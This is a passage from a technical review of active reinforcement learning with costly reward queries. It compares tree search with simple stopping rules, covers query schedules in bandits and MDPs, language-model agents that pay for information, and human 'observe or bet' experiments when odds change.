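The explanation is the same as in the bandit. Suppose the agent has tried both loops and thinks the left one is probably worse. The left loop is still worth exploring, because if it turns out to be better, the agent can go round it many times. BAMCP counts this benefit only if its simulations go on to repeat the better loop, and with longer loops they rarely do. More generally, planning by simulation undervalues any early sacrifice, such as a query cost, whose benefit depends on many good decisions later.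 This test covered only BAMCP, so it doesn't show how much the repairs would help in the Double-Loop.

### Tree search against a simple stopping rule

Tucker and colleagues repeated Schulze and Evans's bandit test with their own methods and with MCCH, the mind-changing cost heuristic of Krueger and colleagues. MCCH did better than BAMCP++. Its reward stayed close to that of an all-knowing policy minus the cost of three queries, even at short horizons. BAMCP++ played at chance until the horizon reached about 15 rounds. MCCH needs a few lines of arithmetic per round, while BAMCP++ runs 200,000 simulations.

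At their usual settings, all the other methods did worse than chance. Their cautious confidence limits make them query too often when there are 40 rounds or fewer. The width of the limits depends on the failure probability δ, which Tucker and colleagues had set to 0.5. When they tuned δ freely, raising it to 50 or 250, Delta Max Regret and Fixed-N matched or beat both MCCH and BAMCP++. With two arms and 40 rounds, raising δ from 0.5 to 50 makes the limits less than a third as wide. The proofs no longer apply at these larger values, because a probability can't exceed 1, and Tucker and colleagues chose the values with this test in mind.

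The comparison shows that a bandit this small doesn't need tree search, but not that MCCH is better wherever both methods apply. MCCH relies on the simple structure of a bandit, in which the agent only has to decide when to stop querying. In problems with many states the agent must also decide where to query, and there Schulze and Evans found that a version of MCCH did worse than BAMCP++ on a set of small random problems.

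### A recent Bayes-adaptive planner

Work on BAMCP has continued, though mostly for problems where observations are free. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hau and Abate, 2026) uses a variant for tasks that a designer states as logical rules, such as visiting one place and then another while always avoiding a third. The variant adds a record of progress on the task to the agent's state and beliefs. A simulation stops and returns a value of zero if the agent can no longer complete the task. This version satisfied the rules more reliably than the original BAMCP.

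In problems with a limited number of states, their rollouts still use a Q-learner trained only on the agent's real experience, the design that failed in ARL. The vicious circle doesn't arise in the same way, because the Q-learner can always learn from the results of real moves, which the agent observes without paying. It would arise if the agent had to pay for each observation. BAMCP's weakness in the Double-Loop could still affect tasks where the agent gets its reward only after a long sequence of correct moves.

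### Language-model agents that pay for information

Agents built on large language models face similar decisions when they choose whether to run a test, search a database or ask a user. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tested how well they weigh the benefit of information against the reward they lose by gathering it. In the simplest task, one of three boxes holds a prize. The agent can check a box, which multiplies its final reward by γ, a number between 0 and 1, or it can commit to a box and end the task. The best policy is to commit if some box holds the prize with probability greater than γ, and otherwise to check the most likely box. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the agent should commit at once if γ = 0.5 and check the first box if γ = 0.9.

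The researchers tested Qwen3-8B, a small language model that can reason step by step before it answers, on 100 such tasks. It followed the best policy in 23% of cases without being told the probabilities and in 94% when it was told them. The first figure is low partly because no agent can reliably follow the best policy without the probabilities. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the model followed the best policy in only 20% of cases, even when it had the probabilities.

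In a more realistic task, the model had to write code that reads a data file of unknown format. It could test one feature of the format at a time or run its code, and each action reduced the reward by an amount that varied by task. The model always tested a feature before first running its code, however large the reductions were. Reinforcement learning raised its average reward from 0.229 to 0.259, but it still tested first every time. When Ding and colleagues gave it an estimate of the likely format based on the file's name, it sometimes ran the code first if that reduced the reward only slightly, and with training its reward rose to 0.268.

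These language-model agents ask early, but the tasks leave them little choice. An agent earns its reward once, when it commits, so it has to buy any information before then. An ARL agent keeps acting and earning after its last query, so it could put off asking, as BAMCP++ mistakenly does at 15 rounds. The experiments with language models therefore provide evidence about the number of queries, but little about their timing. The models tend to follow a fixed habit in how many queries they make and hardly respond to the price.

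*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) reports a similar weakness in agents that keep calling a search tool after they have themselves judged the results useless. Some models stopped sooner when the researchers told them the cost of each call or let them answer from their own knowledge, but they did so whether or not the evidence had been useful. Even adding a running count of useless results to the agent's text at every step didn't make the agents use that count to decide when to stop. The running count was tested only on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, so larger models may respond to it differently.

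Training can improve the stopping decision. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) trains language models in automatically generated environments. In one example, the agent pays to inspect any of 14 options and then picks one. The model had found the best option, worth 93.29, after a few inspections. Before training, it went on to inspect all 14, paid 134 in total and ended with a loss of 40.71. After training, it stopped at eight inspections, paid 27 and kept 66.29, having reasoned that another inspection would help only if it found something dramatically better. The trained model was right to weigh the cost of another inspection against the chance that it would change the choice, but a single example doesn't show how often it makes the right decision.

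A system that chooses between language models comes closer to ARL, because it continues to earn rewards even though it can't see most of them. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (Wei, Pal and colleagues, 2026) studies a bandit algorithm, not itself a language model, that sends each prompt to one of several models. It learns how good an answer was only when it asks a person or a stronger model to judge it. These requests have no price, but the algorithm can make at most m of them in T rounds.

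The algorithm spreads its queries out. If it observes every model's answer to each prompt, it makes one query every T/m prompts (every 100 prompts when T = 10,000 and m = 100). If it observes only the chosen model's answer, it counts the prompts each model has answered and makes a query about that model after every T/m of them. Each query is about the earlier prompt that would be most informative.

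Efroni and colleagues proved that a learner with a capped number of queries in a plain bandit can make them all at the start, because every round is alike and an early answer is as informative as a late one. Here, though, the best model depends on the prompt, and the program doesn't know which prompts are coming. If the first 100 prompts were all about programming and it used up its questions on them, it would learn almost nothing about which model to use for poetry later. Wei and colleagues prove that when the program can see how every model would have answered, asking at regular intervals makes regret fall in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of questions. This is the best possible rate, and it means that four times as many questions halve the regret.

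## Query schedules when actions change the agent's situation

The program that sends prompts to language models spreads out its queries because it can't predict the next prompt. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the agent's next situation depends partly on its own action, and the agent sees that situation even when it doesn't query. It can therefore learn something in a round without a query, so the argument for making every query at the start no longer holds. The agent should sometimes wait before it starts querying, and it should often skip rounds between queries.

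### Learning the map before the rewards

Krueger and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that an agent can learn, without paying any query cost, how its actions move it between states. They wrote that in some situations the best plan is to learn these transitions before learning anything about the rewards, so that later queries go where they are most useful.

Many of the MDPs in this research run in episodes, in which the agent takes a fixed number of steps from a starting state and then returns to it. Suppose that in each episode the agent goes through one of two doors and collects a reward in the room behind it. The reward in a room is either always 1 or always 0, with equal chance. The agent considers it equally likely that the doors lead to the same room or to two different rooms.

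If both doors lead to the same room, a query is useless because the agent ends up there anyway. If they lead to different rooms, one query is enough. The agent keeps choosing the queried room if its reward is 1 and otherwise switches to the other, which raises its expected reward from 0.5 to 0.75 per episode.

An agent that queries in the first of n episodes pays c for certain, but gains 0.25 in each later episode only if there are two rooms. Its advantage over never querying is

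0.125(n − 1) − c.

Another agent goes through the left door in the first episode and the right door in the second, and queries in the second episode only if it finds itself in a new room. Its advantage is

0.125(n − 2) − c/2.

With ten episodes and c = 0.5, the first plan is worth 0.625 and the second 0.75, so the agent should wait. Waiting loses 0.125 on average but saves half a query, so it is better whenever c is above 0.25. With c = 0.1, the agent should query at once and learn the map along the way.

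The proof by Schur and colleagues also fails here because it relies on skipping the rounds without a query. In the example, the agent learns in such a round which room lies behind the door, and it can't learn that without going through the door.

Much of the bandit result still holds if the agent already knows the transitions. We can treat each episode as one round and each way of playing an episode as an arm. The agent then learns nothing from an episode without a query, so it can move that episode to the end without losing anything on average, and it should start any worthwhile querying plan in the first episode. If chance affects where its actions lead, it may still fail to reach the state it wants to ask about, so some early episodes may pass without a query. The argument also requires the agent to return to the start. Otherwise, the queries available in early and late rounds may be entirely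 different.

*Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) studies an extreme case of learning how actions change the state before learning the rewards. A learner explores for as many episodes as it chooses, seeing states and actions but no rewards. It then receives the true rewards and must produce a policy whose expected return is within a set tolerance of the best. The problem imposes this order, and the learner is not trying to earn reward while it explores. An ARL agent does lose reward while it explores, so it should learn only as much about the effects of its actions as it needs to direct its queries.

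### Actions the agent can't avoid

An agent visits some states whatever policy it follows. Krueger and colleagues give the example of the starting board in chess. The reward of an unavoidable action adds the same amount to the return of every policy, so seeing that reward doesn't help the agent choose between policies, and the agent shouldn't query it. A query can still be worthwhile if the reward helps to predict the reward of an avoidable action.

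Schulze and Evans built two small MDPs around this idea. In each, the agent can choose between two actions in one state, the fork, and has only one action in every other state. The agent knows where the actions lead but not what rewards they give.

- In Late Fork, the agent goes through a series of forced steps and reaches the fork at the end. It should query only at the fork.
- In Early Fork, the choice comes first and commits the agent to one of two branches. It should query everywhere, because every reward along a branch counts towards the value of choosing that branch.

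The smallest Late Fork tested has three states, and the first two actions are unavoidable. With c = 0.5, an agent that queries every action in the first three episodes pays 4.5, of which 3 goes on the unavoidable actions, whose rewards can't help it choose. In an Early Fork with five steps per episode, querying each action on one branch once costs 2.5. The agent may need to do this several times, because each reward is only a small part of the branch's total.

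Schulze and Evans tested their tree-search planner, BAMCP++, on the three-state Late Fork with c = 0.5 and Beta(0.5, 0.5) priors for the rewards. In one version the agent knew the transitions, and in the other it knew which actions were available in each state but not where they led. Averaged over 50 runs, BAMCP++ came close to the best possible return when there were more than 17 episodes.

They also recorded how often the agent queried at each step in a run of 20 episodes. The probability of querying was zero at the unavoidable actions and positive at the fork. At least two of every three steps therefore had no queries, so the queries didn't form an unbroken run. But when the agent knows the transitions, the fork is a two-armed bandit played once per episode, with the same prior and query cost as in their bandit tests. The best plan is therefore to query on early visits to the fork and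 then stop. The agent should ask early about each action worth asking about, regardless of the forced steps in between.

### Deciding which actions to query

The simplest rule for an MDP is to query the reward the first N times the agent takes each action in each state. Krueger and colleagues tested this rule against two families of methods. All their agents chose actions by a form of Thompson sampling and used a separate rule to decide when to query.

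The first family of methods chooses N by simulation. Simulated Query Rollout (SQR) draws environments from the agent's beliefs, simulates all the episodes in each for several values of N, and picks the N with the best average result. An approximate version, ASQR, saves time by assuming that the agent learns a queried reward directly, without travelling to it. The agent can also rerun ASQR at the start of every episode, so that N fits the number of episodes left. These methods use the same N for every action, so the agent also pays to query the rewards of actions it can't avoid.

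The second family estimates the value of information (VOI) separately for each action a in each state s, and sets

N(s, a) = k × (episodes left) × VOI(s, a) / c,

where the designer chooses k. An unavoidable action has a VOI of zero, so the agent never queries it. The "greedy" estimate compares the current agent with one that also knows the reward in question. This can miss the value of learning several rewards together, as in Early Fork, where one reward may be too small a part of a branch to change the choice. The "omniscient" estimate instead compares an agent that knows everything with one that knows everything except this reward. Both assume that the agent learns the reward exactly, although a real query gives only one noisy sample. Neither counts the cost of reaching a state that is hard to get to.

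The tests ran for 4,096 episodes with c = 1 and c = 10, in three environments:

- a chain of length 10 with a reward only at the end;
- a "long-Y", also of length 10, in which only the last two states are worth querying because the agent can't avoid the others;
- a 4×4 grid with rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 along the diagonal and 0 elsewhere.

For comparison, the researchers ran agents that queried each action up to 25 times, or that made the same total number of queries without a limit per action. They had tuned the limit of 25 by hand in earlier experiments, which usually isn't possible in a real application.

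As expected, the VOI methods did better in the long-Y because they did not query the unavoidable states. The ASQR methods did better in the chain, and results in the grid were similar. The VOI methods earned more reward in the chain but made so many queries that they did worse overall. Never querying did remarkably well in the chain at the high query cost, which Krueger and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of the task and a prior that was optimistic about the rewards.

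They also noticed that the VOI methods queried relatively little in the early episodes, which they called undesirable. They attributed this to the agent estimating the value of information from a single sampled environment in each episode. Learning a reward may have no value in most sampled environments even when it is valuable on average.

Suppose knowing a certain reward would gain the agent 1 per episode in one sampled environment out of ten, and nothing in the others. The true average is 0.1, so with c = 10 and k = 1 the formula gives N = 41 at the start, and the agent should query in each of the first 41 episodes or so. With one sample per episode, the estimate is usually 0, and the agent doesn't query. In one episode out of ten the estimate is 1, which sets N at about 410. The agent therefore queries in about a tenth of the episodes until roughly episode 2,048, making about 205 queries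 in total. This calculation ignores that the value of knowing the reward falls as the agent learns, but it reproduces both faults, too few queries early and too many in total.

The agents in these tests already knew the transitions, so an episode without a query taught them nothing and they had no good reason to delay querying. For the same reason, the tests can't show whether it helps to learn the transitions before querying. The researchers warned against treating the results as a rigorous evaluation.

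### Where tree search loses to a simple rule

In 2018, Schulze and Evans compared BAMCP++ with two simple rules in MDPs whose transitions the agents had to learn. Both rules ran on top of a Q-learner that occasionally acted at random. First-N queries each action on its first N visits. The other was a version of the mind-changing cost heuristic (MCCH), which queries as long as

c · μ < (episodes left) × (Q_max − V).

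Here V is the value per episode of the best policy known so far, Q_max is an upper limit on what any policy could earn in an episode, and μ is a tuned number that stands in for the queries needed to change the agent's choice of policy. The best possible policy is hard to know in advance, so Q_max can be set to the largest total reward an episode could give, but this makes the agent query for longer. Suppose an episode could give at most 5, but the best policy earns 3. With c = 0.5 and μ = 10, the agent keeps querying until only two episodes are left, even if it found the best policy long before.

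The main test used 25 random MDPs with five states and three actions, over 100 steps, with c = 0.5. The other tests used Late and Early Forks of sizes 4 and 5, for 30 and 50 episodes. The researchers tuned BAMCP++ and First-N on random MDPs only. MCCH did so badly when tuned this way that they tuned it again separately for each task. The table gives the average returns on the random MDPs and the larger Forks.

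| Task | Best possible | BAMCP++ | First-N | MCCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random MDPs | not given | 60.2 | 55.7 | 48.5 |
| Late Fork, size 5, 30 episodes | 30 | 27.4 | 25.6 | 25.7 |
| Late Fork, size 5, 50 episodes | 50 | 43.5 | 45.2 | 42.1 |
| Early Fork, size 5, 30 episodes | 30 | 23.8 | 23.7 | 22.8 |
| Early Fork, size 5, 50 episodes | 50 | 32.9 | 42.9 | 39.3 |

On the random MDPs, BAMCP++ earned more than First-N without making more queries, so it seems to have chosen better where to query. On the Forks, BAMCP++ did best with 30 episodes, though First-N almost matched it on the larger Early Fork. With 50 episodes, First-N did best. The Forks of size 4 followed the same pattern. Some of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but on the larger Early Fork with 50 episodes, First-N led by 10 points, with standard deviations of 6.9 for BAMCP++ and 5.5 for First-N.

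A longer task should be easier for an agent that queries well, because it has more time to use the answers. With 20 more episodes on the larger Early Fork, First-N earned 19.2 more, almost the maximum of 20, while BAMCP++ earned only 9.1 more.

Schulze and Evans attribute this to the size of the search. The larger Early Fork has ten states and 50 episodes of five steps, so the agent must plan over 250 steps. BAMCP++ ran 200,000 simulations per decision, as it did on the small tasks, but here they cover a much smaller share of the possible futures. First-N doesn't plan, so its decisions are no harder in a longer task.

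First-N also suits these tasks. In Early Fork every action is worth querying, so a rule that queries everything wastes little. In Late Fork it wastes queries on the forced steps, but the total loss is fixed, and the reward from the extra episodes soon outweighs it. The researchers add that every reward marked either success or failure, which limits how noisy the rewards can be, and that the actions rarely had nearly equal values. A single N could therefore work everywhere. BAMCP++ was at a further disadvantage on the Forks because it planned with a prior designed for random MDPs. The test doesn't separate this effect from the size of the search.

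The success of First-N is some evidence for asking early about each action, since First-N queries on the first visits. But the results for random MDPs include only total reward and total queries, so they don't show whether BAMCP++ learned any transitions before it started to query.

### Situations that arrive from outside

In a contextual bandit, each round comes with a description, or context, such as details of the user who has just opened a page. The best arm depends on the current context, but the agent's choice doesn't affect the next one. Tucker and colleagues show that a new context can make an agent start querying again after it has stopped, whereas an agent in a plain bandit gets no new information once it stops.

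Suppose 1% of users belong to a type that has nothing in common with the rest. For this type, one arm always gives a reward of 0.5, and another either always gives 0 or always gives 1, with equal probability. There are 10,000 rounds and c = 2. Querying when such a user arrives raises the expected reward by 0.25 for each later user of the type. If the first one appears in round 5,000, about 50 more should follow, so the query is worth 0.25 × 50 − 2 = 10.5. A first query for this type remains worthwhile until about round 9,200, though the agent may have stopped querying about everyone else thousands of rounds earlier.

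Within each type, the queries still come first. If users arrive at a steady rate that the agent knows, delaying a query only leaves fewer later users who could benefit from the answer. If the agent doesn't know the rate, it can learn it without querying, by watching who arrives. It may therefore do better to wait before asking about a type that might never return, just as the agent with two doors should sometimes check where they lead first.

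Real users aren't divided so neatly, and an answer about one helps to predict the rewards of similar ones. Tucker and colleagues assume that the expected reward is a weighted sum of the features of the user and the arm, with unknown weights. Their contextual version of Delta Max Regret keeps a margin of error for every combination of features and looks at the widest one. It pays for an answer only if

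(rounds left) × (widest margin now − widest margin after the answer) > c.

The agent can calculate how much a query would narrow the widest margin before making it, because the new margin depends on the features and not on the reward. A query narrows that margin very little if the reader resembles earlier readers but may narrow it a lot if the reader is unusual, so under this rule the agent can start querying again after a long gap.

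In tests on the Yahoo click records, over 1,000 rounds with query costs of 0.01 and 0.1, the contextual rule did as well as a regression model trained on all the data without query costs. Fixed-N did worse because it made more queries than it needed. The contextual rule has no proven regret bound, while Fixed-N's bound carries over from plain to contextual bandits under the same condition. Making every query first can therefore still achieve the best worst-case growth in regret, T^(2/3), even though it wastes queries on familiar users.

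*Best-of-Both Worlds for linear contextual bandits with paid observations* uses a somewhat different model, in which the learner can pay to see the reward of any arm, including arms it didn't play. Its two algorithms choose at random whether to observe an arm. If the average reward for each context stays the same, they eventually pay only rarely, and regret grows roughly as log T. If an adversary chooses the rewards, they have to keep paying.

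If the number of queries grows as the logarithm of the rounds so far, the agent never stops querying, but only about 8% of its queries in 10,000 rounds fall in the second half. One of the two algorithms sets a single observation rate for all contexts, and its guarantee can become very weak if some context is rare. The other adjusts the rate to the context, which avoids this problem but adds logarithmic factors to its regret.

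*The Cost of Information* (2026) also studies contextual bandits where an adversary chooses the rewards. There too, even a small price for observations makes worst-case regret grow faster. Giving the learner some free observations slows this growth only if their number exceeds a critical threshold. Fewer than that only reduce the total the learner pays.

The rough formula for plain bandits suggests why. With a million rounds and a moderate price, a learner buys on the order of 10,000 observations and loses about as much again through its remaining errors. A thousand free observations replace some of those it would have bought. With 100,000 free observations, it would lose only about 3,000 through errors. The paper's algorithm decides adaptively when to buy, because an adversary can change the rewards after an early run of queries has ended.

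### Rewards that the agent must work to see

In ARL, the agent can see any current reward for the same penalty. Monitored MDPs (Mon-MDPs) drop this assumption. A second process, the monitor, has its own states, actions and rewards, and it determines whether the agent sees the reward of its action. *Beyond Optimism* treats ARL as the special case in which the monitor has an action for asking to see the reward. In other cases, the agent may have to press a button, carry a device or move to an area with sensors. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore have the agent plan which states to visit to see rewards.

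An agent that has to reach a button before it can observe rewards will go through some rounds without observing any. Because the detour to the button loses reward, the agent has a reason to make many observations on one trip. Suppose the detour reduces its total reward by 5 units and each observation reduces it by 1. Ten observations then reduce the total by 15 if made on a single trip and by 60 if made on ten separate trips. The monitor may also be a person who is available only at certain times. The agent should then sometimes wait, as in a bandit with a changing query cost. If the agent doesn't know how the monitor works, it has to learn that before it can plan its observations. Kazemipour and colleagues found that their algorithm learned much faster when it knew the monitor's rules in advance.

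In the button example from *Beyond Optimism*, a small coin lies near the agent's starting point and a large one at the far end. An optimistic agent never pushes the button, which carries a penalty, so it keeps taking the small coin without seeing its value.

The method in that paper keeps exploration separate from the agent's value estimates. At step t, the agent finds the state-action pair it has tried the fewest times, N_min. If log t / N_min is above a threshold, it heads for that pair, and otherwise it takes the action that looks best. With a threshold of 0.1, each pair needs about 92 tries by step 10,000 and only 23 more by step 100,000, so exploration becomes rarer but never ends. The method needs no prior or known horizon, and its guarantee that the agent eventually finds the best policy depends on trying every pair infinitely often. An agent that knew its horizon and wanted to keep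 its costs down would have a reason to stop exploring.

Some rewards may be impossible to see. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) describes a problem as "hopeless" if, for example, the agent can never observe any reward. If only some rewards are permanently hidden, Kazemipour and colleagues aim for the policy that would be best if each of those had its lowest possible value. In their example, going right leads to a snake and going up leads to gold. Going left leads to either a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold, but the agent can never see which, so it should go up.

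At first, the agent doesn't know which rewards it can never observe. If it stays optimistic about those, it will keep trying to see them forever. If it assumes the worst too soon, it may never try to see a reward that is merely hard to observe. The algorithm assumes the worst about any reward it hasn't yet seen, but periodically switches to a second learner whose only task is to observe such rewards. After enough failed attempts, the agent keeps the pessimistic value and stops asking without ever having seen the reward, which can't happen in ARL.

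## Why changing rewards call for repeated queries

In the examples so far, answers could be hard to get or useless, but they never went out of date. The proofs that an agent should query first and then stop rely on this, because they require a query to be as informative about the last round as about the next one.

Suppose again that a safe arm always gives 0.5, a new arm gives either 1 or 0, and c = 0.5. This time, the new arm has a 10% chance of resetting between consecutive rounds, and each reset sets its payoff to 1 or 0 by a fresh coin flip. Half of the resets leave the payoff unchanged, so it switches about once every 20 rounds.

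If the agent queries the new arm and sees a 1, there is a 0.9^k chance that no reset happens in the next k rounds. After a reset the arm pays 0.5 on average, so k rounds later the agent expects

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9^k.

This is 0.95 in the next round and about 0.67 ten rounds later. After a 0 the agent expects 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.9^k from the new arm, which is always below 0.5, so it returns to the safe arm. The two answers are equally likely, so the query gains an average of 0.25 × 0.9^k in the k-th later round. Over all later rounds, the gain is

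0.25 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …) = 0.25 × 9 = 2.25.

With resets, a single query is worth at most 2.25 before subtracting its cost c, however long the horizon, so an agent should never query if c is above 2.25. When the arm never changed, a query gained 0.25 in every later round, or about 250 over 1,000 rounds.

### Where the proofs break

The shifting argument relies on the agent's beliefs staying the same in a round without a query. With resets, the last answer becomes less reliable during such a round, so the next query becomes more useful.

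Suppose the agent has just seen a 1. If it queries again in the next round, the chance of seeing a 0 is only 5%. Seeing a 0 would save it 4.5 on average, because it would otherwise stay with a poor arm. The query is therefore worth 0.05 × 4.5 = 0.225, less than its cost of 0.5. If the agent waits until the tenth round, the chance of a 0 is about 33% and the query is worth about 1.47, so the best plan leaves a gap between queries.

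The proof by Schur and colleagues fails when rewards change because their new policy skips the rounds in which the original policy doesn't query. If the original policy queries the new arm in rounds 1 and 11, the two observed rewards match with probability 0.67. If the new policy queries it in rounds 1 and 2, they match with probability 0.95. Because the observed rewards follow a different distribution, the new policy may make different choices.

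### How often to ask again

The simplest way to keep up with the changes is to query in every L-th round and follow the latest answer in between. On average the new arm pays 0.5 in the queried rounds, the same as the safe arm, so a query costs just c. The answer is then useful for L − 1 rounds. Each cycle gains

2.25 × (1 − 0.9^(L − 1)) − c,

and dividing by L gives the gain per round. With c = 0.5 and L = 10, a cycle gains 1.378 − 0.5 = 0.878, or about 0.088 per round above the safe arm. No other cycle length does better. Querying every 5 rounds gains about 0.055 per round, and so does querying every 30.

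An agent that queries once and then stops gains at most 2.25 − 0.5 = 1.75 in total, while an agent that queries every tenth round gains about 88 over 1,000 rounds. Querying for longer at the start would not help the agent that stops, because those answers also go out of date. Its gain per round shrinks towards zero as the horizon grows.

The agent can do slightly better by using the answers to time its next query. After a 1, it is pulling the new arm anyway, so a query costs only c. After a 0, it must leave the safe arm to query, which also loses some reward. The best plan is to query again 9 rounds after a 1 and 12 rounds after a 0, which raises the gain from 0.0878 to 0.0888 per round. If the agent knows when the task ends, it should not query in the last three rounds, because too little time remains to recover the cost.

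The best gap depends on how fast the arm changes. These are the figures for c = 0.5.

| Chance of a reset per round | Most that one query can gain, before its cost | Best gap between queries | Gain per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 250 | 80 rounds | 0.231 |
| 0.01 | 24.75 | 27 rounds | 0.192 |
| 0.05 | 4.75 | 13 rounds | 0.129 |
| 0.1 | 2.25 | 10 rounds | 0.088 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 9 rounds | 0.037 |
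| 0.4 | 0.375 | never query | 0 |

If the arm changes very slowly and the task is short, the agent should still query early and then stop. With a reset chance of 0.001 and 80 rounds, for example, it should query once at the start. If the reset chance is above one in three, an answer goes out of date before the agent can earn back the query cost of 0.5, so it shouldn't query at all. An agent that believes rewards change very fast therefore behaves like one for which queries cost too much.

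### A change the agent can't see

The agent in these calculations knows that the new arm can reset, so after every round without a query it moves its estimate a little closer to 0.5. Eventually it is unsure enough to query again.

By contrast, an agent that assumes fixed rewards never queries again once it has seen a 1, because it is then certain that the new arm always gives a reward of 1. If the arm's reward later drops to 0, the agent keeps pulling it and expecting 1, since it sees neither the zeros nor the resulting loss in total reward. A single query would reveal the mistake, but the agent believes it has nothing to learn from one.

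In the reset example, this agent does no worse than the safe arm in the long run, because an outdated answer is useless but not harmful. It can do much worse than the safe arm if rewards tend to fall when they change. Suppose the new arm has just given a reward of 1 and 999 rounds remain. In each round, the arm has a 1% chance of breaking down and giving 0 forever. An agent that never checks ends up about 400 units behind the safe arm. An agent that queries every 14 rounds, and returns to the safe arm when it sees a 0, ends up about 42 units ahead.

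In an ordinary bandit, the agent would see a 0 as soon as the arm broke and would lose very little. It would still have to recheck the other arms, since one of them may have improved. In ARL, it must also pay to check the arm it is pulling.

An agent can also be unsure whether rewards change. Suppose it starts out thinking an arm is equally likely to be fixed or to have a 10% chance of resetting each round, and it queries every ten rounds. Answers from a fixed arm always agree, while each answer from a changing arm agrees with the previous one only 67% of the time. If five checks in a row agree with the first answer, the probability that the arm can change falls to 12%, and after ten it falls to 2%. The agent should wait longer between checks as the answers keep agreeing, whereas an agent that rules out change from the start never makes the checks that could correct it.

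### Watching or betting

Psychologists have studied how people handle this choice since the 1960s. In *Information versus reward in binary choices* (1966), Amos Tversky and Ward Edwards had people play a 1,000-trial game. One of two lights came on in each trial, and the more frequent light came on 70% of the time for some players and 60% for others. Players could either watch which light came on or bet on one without seeing the result. A correct bet won 5 cents and a wrong one lost 5 cents. Psychologists now call this the "observe or bet" task.

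A bet corresponds to an unqueried pull in ARL and an observation to a query, with two differences. One observation gives information about both options, since exactly one light comes on. The cost of observing also varies, because a player who observes gives up a bet. At the start, a bet is worth nothing on average. Once the player knows which light comes on 70% of the time, a bet on it is worth 2 cents on average, so each further observation costs 2 cents.

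When the odds are fixed, the best plan is to observe for several trials in a row and then, in every remaining trial, bet on the light that came on more often. If a player knows that the odds are 70:30 but not which light is more likely, the player should observe until one light is about eight ahead, which takes 20 trials on average.

The players observed about ten times as often as they should have, and they spread their observations over the whole game. They also divided their bets between the two lights, many roughly in proportion to what they had seen. A player who bets on a 70% light only 70% of the time wins 58% of the bets and earns 0.8 cents per bet instead of 2.

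### When the odds can change

Navarro and Newell (2014), in *Information versus reward in a changing world*, asked whether people keep observing because the world outside the laboratory does change. They simulated a player who starts with a Beta(5,5) belief about how often the blue light comes on, and who bets only when at least 75% sure which light is more frequent. After two blue lights in a row, the player is 73% sure that blue is more frequent, and after three it is 81% sure. If the player assumes the odds are fixed, it then bets on blue for the rest of the game.

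Another simulated player assumes a 5% chance in each trial that the odds are redrawn. Three blue lights make this player about 79% sure, and its confidence falls a little with every bet, because the odds could have changed unseen. After about three bets its confidence is below 75%, and the player observes again.

Navarro and Newell had both simulated players play a 50-trial game with fixed odds and one where the odds changed partway through. A correct bet won a point and a wrong bet lost one.

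| | Odds stay fixed | Odds change |
|---|---|---|
| Player that assumes fixed odds | 29 | −11 |
| Player that assumes a 5% chance of change | 21 | 15 |

The player that wrongly expected change lost 8 points, and the one that wrongly expected none lost 26. These scores come from one sequence of lights for each case, and the 75% threshold is illustrative, so they are more useful for showing how the two strategies work than for estimating average losses. The threshold also doesn't depend on how many trials remain, although a player near the end of a game has less reason to observe.

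In their experiment, 108 people recruited online each played five games of 50 trials. Each game used a new machine whose two lights were split 70:30, but people were not told the size of the split. The odds were fixed in half of the design. In the other half, people learned that the odds could occasionally change, and the odds changed once in four of the five games.

People in both conditions observed most in the first ten trials. Those with fixed odds observed more than the others in those trials and less afterwards, so they came closer to querying early and then stopping. In the last four blocks of ten trials, people in both conditions also observed less as they played more games.

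The first, third and fifth games used the same sequence of lights in both conditions. In the first game, the two groups behaved alike, even though one had been told to expect changes. In the third and fifth, the people who had met changing machines observed less at the start and more later than the other group did. Because the lights were the same, the difference must have come from what people had learned in earlier games.

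Navarro and Newell then fitted their model to each person's choices to find the rate of change that best explained them. People with fixed odds behaved as if the odds changed in 3.5% of trials, or nearly twice a game. People with changing odds behaved as if they changed in 7.5% of trials, when the true rate was 1.6%. People with fixed odds also wanted to be 71% sure before they bet, while those with changing odds wanted to be only 63% sure. Settling for less evidence makes sense when the evidence will soon be out of date.

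The model matched average behaviour closely, but it used ten parameters for each person's 25 blocks of trials. Its only explanation for someone returning to observing after they have started betting is also that they expect change. Any other cause, such as poor memory or curiosity, would have raised the estimated rate too.

### A forgetful player and a cautious one

*Learning and choosing in an uncertain world* (Navarro, Newell and Schulze, 2016) continued this work in both fixed and changing environments. It compared four models of adult behaviour, and *To observe or to bet?* (Yiu, Sandbrink and Gopnik, 2024) later used the best one. In this model, the player keeps a running tally of the evidence. Seeing a reward on the left option adds 1, seeing a reward on the right option subtracts 1, and a bet adds nothing. The old tally also shrinks by a fraction α on every trial. The player tends to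 bet once the tally is far enough from zero. The required distance stays constant for part of the game and then falls steadily until the last trial.

Suppose α = 0.1 and the required distance is 2. After three observations of the left option, the tally is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. After three bets it has shrunk to 1.98, below the required 2, so the player observes again. With α = 0 the tally would stay at 3, and the player would observe again only because of the random variation that the model also allows.

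Yiu and colleagues call α forgetfulness, and in a fixed world its best value is zero. But a player who remembers everything should also give old observations less weight if they expect the world to change. A fitted α therefore doesn't show whether a player is forgetting or expecting change.

Some evidence suggests that expectations matter. *Human Belief State-Based Exploration and Exploitation* (Horvath, Colcombe and colleagues, 2021) reports that Tversky and Edwards's players observed more if they wrongly believed that the odds were changing. It also reports that uncertainty explained when people in the 2016 study switched between observing and betting, in both the fixed and changing versions. According to Yiu and colleagues, the adults in the 2016 study came close to the best behaviour after playing the game several times. This improvement is easier to explain if people start with a wrong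 expectation and correct it than if they forget what they saw.

Horvath and colleagues tested a related choice. In each of 160 trials, 24 adults chose between a square and a triangle. The better shape won a point 85% of the time and the worse shape 15% of the time. Otherwise, the choice lost a point. The shapes swapped roles every 17 to 23 trials. Participants saw the result only when they chose the shape on one particular side of the screen, and the shapes moved between the sides at random.

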